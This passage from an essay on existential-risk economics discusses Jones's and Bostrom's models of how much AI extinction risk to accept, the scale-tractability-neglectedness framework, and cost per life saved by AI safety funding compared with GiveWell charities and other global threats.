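Ord replied that caring equally about people in every century need not lead to extreme sacrifice. Many people believe that everyone matters equally wherever they were born, yet accept limits on what a government can make its citizens give up for foreigners, and longtermists can accept similar limits. He proposed raising spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, and perhaps eventually to 1% of the world's income. He thought this was close to what Shulman and Thornley wanted, but their $400 billion covers a decade, so his long-term target is several times higher.

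One of the chapter's authors granted that other arguments for longtermism avoid the problem, but objected that a government can't use them to work out how much risk a project must remove per billion dollars to deserve funding. Ord seems right that longtermists need not support extreme policies. But once a government limits what it may ask of citizens, the size of its budget depends mostly on where it sets the limit, and the number of future people has little bearing on where that should be. Cost-benefit analysis sets a clear threshold, but officials can apply it only if they know how much risk a project removes.

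### Growth against extinction risk

So far, AI has appeared only as a danger. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for its benefits. Suppose that consumption grows by 10% in every year that people use advanced AI, but that each year of use also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

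value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < 10% ÷ 1% = 10

A year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, or six times annual consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. At some point, they should therefore stop accepting existential risk from AI in exchange for more consumption. If the annual risk were 2%, they should stop when the ratio reaches 5. Americans have already passed that point, so they should not take the risk at all.

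How long people should keep using the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of 4%. The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. In Jones's example with γ at 2, death counts as 0, a year of life for an average American counts as 6, and a year with unlimited wealth counts as only 7.

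Jones also considers a single gamble, in which people either adopt AI permanently and face the whole risk at once, or never adopt it. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Consumption becomes unlimited | Growth rises to 10% and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

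Longer lives make much more difference than wealth when γ is 2 or 3, because extra years of life do not lose value in the way extra consumption does. This model includes people born later. Giving them more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it above 90% if AI also halves death rates, because the model then has many more people enjoying much longer lives.

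Jones prefers the rows with γ at 2 or 3, partly because a value of 1 or less would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. But Lashkari cites studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income, and calculates that they imply a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8. The evidence that life is valuable enough to justify safety spending could therefore also justify enormous gambles for wealth. Using it to justify such gambles would be a mistake, because the studies compare ordinary incomes and show little about what people would do with 55 times as much money.

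The single gamble allows for ordinary growth without AI, but the first model does not. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's work, adds growth of 2% a year after people stop using AI. In one case, this cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15, because stopping no longer means stagnation. Jones told Stanford GSB (2024) that none of his results were predictions or prescriptions. They are most useful for showing that people who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether to take it, because they value wealth and longer lives differently.

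### What delay costs people now alive

Bostrom's maxipok rule puts avoiding existential catastrophe first, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out what follows if only people alive today count. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

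He supposes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligent medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If launching a superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever x is below 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

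Waiting might make the launch safer, so a high limit does not mean that people should hurry. Bostrom's model gives these best delays when safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Risk if launched now | Best delay | Best delay if people discount the future by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

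The reasoning is easiest to follow at 20%. A year's delay lowers the risk by two percentage points. But in the model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch, so the delay costs them

0.025 × 80% = 2 percentage points

of their chance of a very long life. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so they should not wait long.

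However, an annual death rate of 2.5% is about three times the real one. If 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million die each year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom gets his figure by assuming that people with 40 years left face the same risk every year, but most of them will die when they are old. With realistic death rates, the best delay at a 20% risk would be several years instead of eight months. Waiting would still mean a terrible loss of life, but the model makes short delays look much worse than they are.

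The 97% limit also depends on counting 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, and some of his later calculations allow for this. He also admits that a treatment for ageing from another source, such as less powerful AI, could justify waiting much longer for superintelligence, because people would not need it to avoid an early death.

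Bostrom often favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the system to study. That is plausible, but the strategy requires a company or government to stop just when its rivals are catching up, and to keep the system contained during the pause.

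People would also disagree about when to launch. An old or seriously ill person may have only a few years to wait, while a healthy child could wait decades for a safer system. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date, since the sick and the poor have less to lose. Many old people might still prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, though he replies that the young also love their parents and grandparents.

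In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the argument for acceleration "abhorrent". He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic complained that the paper assumed away "almost all moral and practical problems" but would still encourage people to rush. Bostrom replied that he does not think ethics should count only existing people, and that he was examining one part of a more complicated view. The paper says that it does not imply any particular policy.

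Even so, it suggests that a person-affecting view does more than make extinction less bad. The view also makes ordinary deaths weigh heavily against delay, because it doesn't count future generations, whose interests might otherwise outweigh those deaths. This matters most for a ban or a long pause. Safety research that can continue while AI develops doesn't require the same delay, so people who disagree about when to launch could agree to fund it.

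### How much risk a dollar removes

Jones, Shulman and Thornley have evidence for the value of a life, and surveys provide some evidence about the size of the risk. How much spending would reduce that risk is much less certain. The table shows the reduction that $100 billion would buy under several assumptions. It includes an optimistic estimate that Tarsney cited and Tarsney's own deliberately pessimistic one.

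| Assumption | Percentage points removed by $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Tarsney's pessimistic assumption | 0.0000002 |
| Jones's main case, first $100 billion | 0.001 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 0.025 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 0.125 |
| The optimistic estimate | 1 |

If only American lives count and each is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even when it cuts the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, it must cut the risk by about 0.02 points. The first two assumptions fall short of both thresholds, and the other three meet them. The estimates do not all cover the same dangers, but that cannot explain why the largest is five million times the smallest. By comparison, the Department of Transportation's highest value for a life is less than two and a half times its lowest.

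The first few billion dollars would probably do more good than the average billion in a very large programme. Only about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, so some promising projects must have gone without staff. On Jones's curve, though, the first billion is hardly more effective than the hundredth. But a small field may also lack the senior researchers to use a sudden increase in funding well. If safety work speeds up dangerous capabilities, as Nielsen fears, extra money could even do net harm.

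Better evidence would have to be about particular programmes. Surveys usually measure how likely researchers think extinction is, but an official setting a budget needs to know how much that probability would fall if, for example, an institute that tests AI models received another $1 billion. Forecasters could estimate that reduction before and after a programme's first results, and a government could compare their estimates with the break-even point. Until then, cost-benefit analysis makes a good case for a much larger programme that starts in the billions and grows if it works. It does not yet support spending several per cent of GDP, and a programme whose benefits exceed its costs might still do less good than another use of the same money.

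## Comparing existential risk with other problems

Donors and governments can't spend the same money on both AI safety and mosquito nets, so they have to choose. Effective altruists try to find out how a given amount of money or work can do the most good. Their standard method for comparing problems is to score each one by scale, tractability (how easy it is to make progress) and neglectedness. Critics mostly dispute whether neglectedness should count at all.

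### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 while working for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains the formula to people who are choosing a career. Each factor is a ratio:

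- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When one multiplies the three, "percentage of the problem solved" appears once below the line and once above it, so it cancels. "Percentage increase in resources" cancels in the same way. That leaves

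good done ÷ extra dollar

which is what a donor wants to know.

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and the world spends $10 million a year on fighting it. Solving 1% of the problem saves 1,000 lives. If a 1% increase in spending would solve another 0.05% of the problem, and costs $100,000, then the extra money saves

1,000 × 0.05 ÷ $100,000 = 0.0005 lives per dollar

or one life for every $2,000. If the world already spent $1 billion a year on the disease and the first two factors were the same, a 1% increase would cost $10 million and each life would cost $200,000.

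80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold difference, so people can add scores instead of multiplying them. It puts spending on global health at about $300 billion a year, roughly 700 to 1,100 times what the world's AI safety staff probably cost. This puts AI safety about six points ahead on neglectedness alone. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by at least four points, but it doesn't take the largest differences literally, because the scores can put one problem 10,000 times ahead of another.

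The score for scale depends heavily on moral views. 80,000 Hours treats cutting extinction risk by one percentage point as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. If only people alive today counted, and they had 40 years left on average, the cut would save about 3.3 billion years in total. Saving a billion years annually would exceed that total in the fourth year. The higher value comes from counting future generations, so anyone who holds a person-affecting view should give extinction a lower score.

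The result also depends on how broadly a problem is defined. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to rough calculations of this kind, warns against using a broad version of a problem to estimate its importance and a narrow version to estimate spending. With AI, it is easy to count every way it could end humanity but leave out spending on the engineers who make AI systems secure and reliable for commercial reasons.

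### Whether neglect is a good sign

Neglect is a reason to prioritise a problem because extra resources have diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources does about the same amount of good. Raising spending from $100 million to $200 million would then do about as much good as raising it from $10 billion to $20 billion, at a hundredth of the cost.

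*Against neglectedness* (2017) objects that solving some problems brings benefits only once they are completely solved. A half-finished vaccine protects nobody, and a superintelligence with nearly the right goals might still be fatal. If the solution takes a fixed amount of work, each hour is worth the same, no matter how many hours other people have already put in.

This would be a good objection if anyone knew how much work alignment needed. Suppose instead that the total cost is equally likely to be $1–10 billion, $10–100 billion or $100 billion–$1 trillion. Each tenfold increase in spending then has the same chance of producing the solution but costs ten times as much as the one before. Early money therefore has the best chance per dollar, even though a partial solution has no value.

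The essay also argues that returns diminish more slowly in larger problems, and that crowded fields can still contain excellent opportunities because people often choose badly. It found, for example, that only four of 76 British animal charities seemed to focus on factory farming. In reply, 80,000 Hours accepted that such points probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but denied that they reverse the ranking. That conclusion is plausible when one field has hundreds of times as much money as the other, but much less so when it has five times as much.

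Returns can also rise at first. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), Saulius Šimčikas looked into problems that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of fish used as bait, and found that the first person has to learn everything from scratch. Donny Feng thinks most real fields follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a period of rapid gains and then a levelling off. Feng's main example is solar power, where investment lowers costs and makes further investment more useful. Politics can work similarly. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) points out that each additional protester can make a demonstration more powerful.

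AI safety research has probably passed the slow start, because it already has organisations, training programmes and over a thousand staff. A campaign for a treaty on superintelligence may still be at that stage. The first 70 British lawmakers to support a ban changed no law, but they might make it easier to recruit the next 70. Funders of such a campaign should therefore consider how close it is to succeeding, and its neglectedness is a poor guide to that.

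A field may also be small because nothing works. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a reason to prioritise a problem only if other people neglect it for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health but has very few research institutes devoted to preventing it, partly because many scientists think the problem is too hard. Governments seem to neglect extinction risk from AI mainly because they doubt the danger, which isn't evidence about whether research would help. Researchers' lack of a plan for superintelligence is a better reason to suspect that the problem is intractable.

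The worst case is that safety research speeds up AI, as Nielsen fears, and makes the problem bigger. The tractability scores that 80,000 Hours uses run from 0, for solving 0.01% of a problem by doubling the effort, to 8, for solving all of it. They have no place for work that does harm. The possibility matters a great deal, however. If a programme has a 60% chance of cutting extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected cut is

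0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01 percentage points

or only a fifth of what the programme would achieve if it were sure to help. At even odds it is worth nothing, however neglected the field is.

Some critics would drop neglectedness. A contributor quoted on the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page calls it "just a heuristic for tractability", useful for scanning thousands of problems but no substitute for asking what more money would do. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have replaced it in their own framework with "leverage", which measures how existing work affects the value of additional work and so allows for rising returns. Defenders reply that the good done per dollar is hard to estimate in one step, and that people's guesses about the separate factors are more reliable. That defence is sensible when nobody can estimate the result directly, but a rough direct estimate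 is possible for extinction and global health.

### Lives saved per dollar

The following figures are an illustration, since no one knows how much safety money can buy. Suppose that $10 billion cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

0.0001 × 8.2 billion = 820,000

and each costs about $12,200. A charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save two million people with the same money. To match it, the safety programme would have to cut the risk by

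2 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.024 percentage points

The $5,000 figure is realistic. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (September 2025) estimates that saving a life costs an average of $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their children, and $5,500 with mosquito nets. To match a cost of $3,500 per life, the safety programme would need to cut the risk by 0.035 percentage points. To match $5,500, it would need to cut the risk by 0.022 points.

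The effect of safety spending is unknown, and it matters far more than these differences. The table scales some of the estimates from cost-benefit analysis to the same $10 billion, on the assumption that the effect is proportional to the money.

| Assumption | Cut in risk from $10 billion, in percentage points | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's main case | 0.0001 | $1.2 million |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 0.0025 | $49,000 |
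| The illustration above | 0.01 | $12,200 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 0.0125 | $9,800 |
| The optimistic estimate that Tarsney cites | 0.1 | $1,200 |

Shulman and Thornley's programme saves lives for less money than GiveWell's charities only on the optimistic estimate. The programme is mostly about pandemics, and a catastrophe as they define it could leave three billion survivors, so the true costs per life might be 60% higher than estimated. A programme can pass the American government's cost-benefit test and still be far less cost-effective than these charities, because the government will pay about $10 million to save a life at home, while charities can save one abroad for about $5,000.

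Counting years of life instead of lives makes extinction spending look worse, because GiveWell's charities mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. At 40 years each, the illustrative programme saves a year of life for about $305. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets the foundation's current limit for health grants at $100 per year of healthy life. (Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety.)

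The comparison also shifts in favour of extinction spending because the best health charities could not absorb a sudden $10 billion at their present cost per life saved. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that, as its funds grew, GiveWell lowered its minimum standard from eight times the value of giving cash to poor people to six times. Coefficient Giving has halved its own standard. If the cost of saving a life rose to $10,000 as spending grew, $10 billion spent on reducing extinction risk would need to cut that risk by only 0.012 percentage points to save as many expected lives.

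Counting future generations makes a bigger difference. Even in Thorstad's pessimistic model, with a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it makes a reduction in risk five times as valuable. That lowers the illustrative cost to about $2,400 per life, half the charity's cost per life. The children the charity saves may also have descendants, so a fair comparison would credit it with some extra lives. But anyone who expects a long future and counts the people in it will usually favour reducing extinction risk, while someone who counts only people alive today would need to be optimistic about what safety funding can achieve to favour it.

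### Pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and poverty

Other threats also compete for money meant to protect humanity's future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament specifically estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, but the tournament had no comparable question about climate change.

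Spending is hard to compare because each field counts different things. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on pandemic preparedness and was about $10 billion short, which implies it was spending roughly $20 billion. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's budget for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was about $2.5 billion in 2024. For climate change, Feng cites a Bloomberg figure of $386 billion for renewable energy investment in the first half of 2025. The AI figure is the rough estimate from staff numbers, and it may be much too low.

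| Threat | Existential catastrophe within a century (Ord) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters; experts) | Yearly spending | Known remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 0.38%; 3% | $0.3–0.4 billion | None proven for superintelligence |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.01%; 1% | $20 billion, for all pandemics | Vaccines, protective equipment, early detection |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.07%; 0.55% | $2.5 billion, United States only | Arms control, fewer warheads |
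| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | – | Over $700 billion, renewable energy only | Clean energy |

Ord, the superforecasters and the experts all rank AI as the largest risk. Ord's figure for nuclear war is much lower than the 5% that Shulman and Thornley used, because theirs includes wars that would kill billions but that humanity would probably recover from. People who care mainly about the deaths of those now alive should therefore rank nuclear war higher than its place in the table.

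AI also gets the least money for its share of the risk. On the experts' figures, it is three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction. Taking $350 million as the spending on AI safety, the ratio of risk to money is higher for AI by a factor of

3 × ($20 billion ÷ $350 million) ≈ 170

and on the superforecasters' figures by more than 2,000. If a 1% increase in spending removed the same share of the risk in both fields, an extra dollar would do 170 times as much to prevent extinction if it went to AI.

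That condition is doubtful. A 2022 post by Thomas Kwa, listed on the EA Forum, puts most problems within a factor of 100 of one another in tractability, but only under certain assumptions, and *ITN 201* advises care with this rule. Better masks and faster vaccines would almost certainly help in a pandemic, whatever its origin. For superintelligence, the only comparable measure anyone can point to is not building it.

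Cutting arsenals is a remedy for the threat of nuclear war that governments have already used. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in recent years. Figures for spending on prevention leave out spending that makes the problem worse. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that the nine nuclear powers spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, around 40 times the American budget for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Figures for AI safety spending likewise leave out the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that companies spend on more capable systems. A small change in what governments or companies build could matter more than a large increase in the safety budget.

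Climate change is the least neglected of the four, but most of the money comes from investors who expect a profit. Solar power supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity, according to Feng, so much remains to be done. A donor's extra million would hardly change the total, but it might do a lot in a neglected area such as farming emissions. The stronger reason to rank climate change below AI as an extinction risk is that few researchers expect it to kill everyone. It could still kill or impoverish huge numbers of people, which makes it a high priority on other grounds.

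Poverty kills on a similar scale to the expected toll from AI. GiveWell counts 4.33 million deaths a year among children under five in poorer countries, and about seven-eighths of these children would live if they had the survival rates of rich countries. That is 3.8 million avoidable deaths a year. If one spreads the experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI evenly over 78 years, the expected loss is

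0.03 × 8.2 billion ÷ 78 ≈ 3.2 million lives a year

while the superforecasters' estimate gives 400,000. The children's deaths are certain to happen unless someone prevents them, and doctors know how to prevent most of them. The expected deaths from AI may never occur at all, but if they do, they will all come at once and nobody will be left to recover.

### Reasons not to rank everything on one scale

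Calculations like these count a life saved in the same way whoever would have caused the death. But claims of justice can depend on who caused the harm. A company whose hiring software rejects people because of their race owes them a remedy, even if the money would do more good in a malaria clinic. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich countries help to cause poverty, for example through unfair trade rules and by recognising dictators' right to borrow in their countries' names. If he is right, aid to the poor is partly compensation, which rich countries would still owe even if spending the money elsewhere had a small chance of preventing extinction.

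Some philosophers also think that the people with the most at stake should come first, even when helping others would save more lives in total. In the provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where GiveWell has supported vaccination, about one in 13 unvaccinated children dies of a vaccine-preventable disease before the age of five, according to its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026). Vaccination removes much of this risk of nearly 8%. The illustrative safety programme lowers each person's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, hundreds of times less, so on this view the child has the stronger claim. The view's weakness is that it can give no weight to how many people are helped, and few people would let a million die to spare one person a slightly larger risk.

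Justice can also count in favor of AI safety. A company that builds a superintelligence would be imposing a risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it, and those people have a claim against the company now. This is a good reason to make AI developers pay for safety, through regulation or levies, before taking money from aid budgets.

Aid to the poor also has much better evidence behind it. Researchers have tested the main programmes in randomised trials, and one large trial found that giving young children an antibiotic reduced child mortality by about 14%. GiveWell still calls its figures "extremely rough" and advises people not to take them literally. Its estimates of the cost of saving a life range from $1,000 to $8,500 across its vitamin A programmes, but that range is less than tenfold, compared with a thousandfold in the table on safety spending.

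Weak evidence should carry less weight, even for someone who maximises expected value and already includes uncertainty in the calculation. 80,000 Hours itself starts by assuming that a programme is not very effective, and revises this assumption only as far as the evidence justifies. A donor should therefore give much less weight to an estimate of $1,200 per life based on a guess than to an estimate of $5,000 based on trials. Thorstad adds that doubts about the arguments for an AI catastrophe make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. His argument is strongest for donors who think the risk is far below 1%.

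### Spreading money across problems

A donor who cannot settle these questions could fund several problems at once. For a large funder, diminishing returns are reason enough to do so. If a foundation with $10 billion is the only funder of two fields with logarithmic returns, and doubling the first field's budget does three times as much good as doubling the second's, the foundation does the most good by giving $7.5 billion to the first and $2.5 billion to the second. A gift of $1,000 barely affects returns in either field, so it does the most good if all of it goes to the better one. 80,000 Hours similarly advises individuals to concentrate on one or two areas, but expects a large group of people to spread out.

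Moral uncertainty may be a reason for small donors to spread their money as well. If they weight each moral theory by its probability, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives outweigh everything else. Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a parliament instead, in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. Delegates who count only people alive today might accept some spending on the far future in exchange for most of the health budget. This prevents one theory from determining every decision, but it gives no precise answer because the outcome depends on how the delegates bargain.

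Coefficient Giving has long divided its money in a similar way, which it calls "worldview diversification". In July 2026 it raised that year's funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion while continuing to expand its work on advanced AI. Moral uncertainty was only a minor reason for the increase. The main reason was that the foundation expected much more money to be available later, some of it from very volatile assets, and wanted to save lives while it was still cheap to do so. It also thought that AI, if handled safely, might make the world so rich that fewer people would need aid. One of its leaders saw the GiveWell grants as a modestly useful form of diversification, while another thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis already accounted for this.

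If a donor splits money between two problems and is right that one is ten times as pressing as the other, every dollar that goes to the less pressing one does a tenth of the good it could have done. This loss is smaller when the ranking is unreliable, and the estimates for AI safety are unreliable enough that a reasonable person could rank it well above or well below global health. Funding several problems also protects a large funder from achieving nothing if its favourite theory is wrong.

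How much the two causes compete for money depends on who is spending it. *Everything is neglected* points out that any field looks underfunded next to a richer one, and recommends comparing only the options that a funder is actually choosing between. Bostrom's comparison with dung beetles is of little use by that standard, since no funder is choosing between research on beetles and research on human extinction. Charitable giving has stayed at about 2% of income for decades, so a new donation to AI safety may well replace a donation to another charity. But a government can double its AI safety institute's budget by taking the money from subsidies for computing centres rather than from vaccination programmes.
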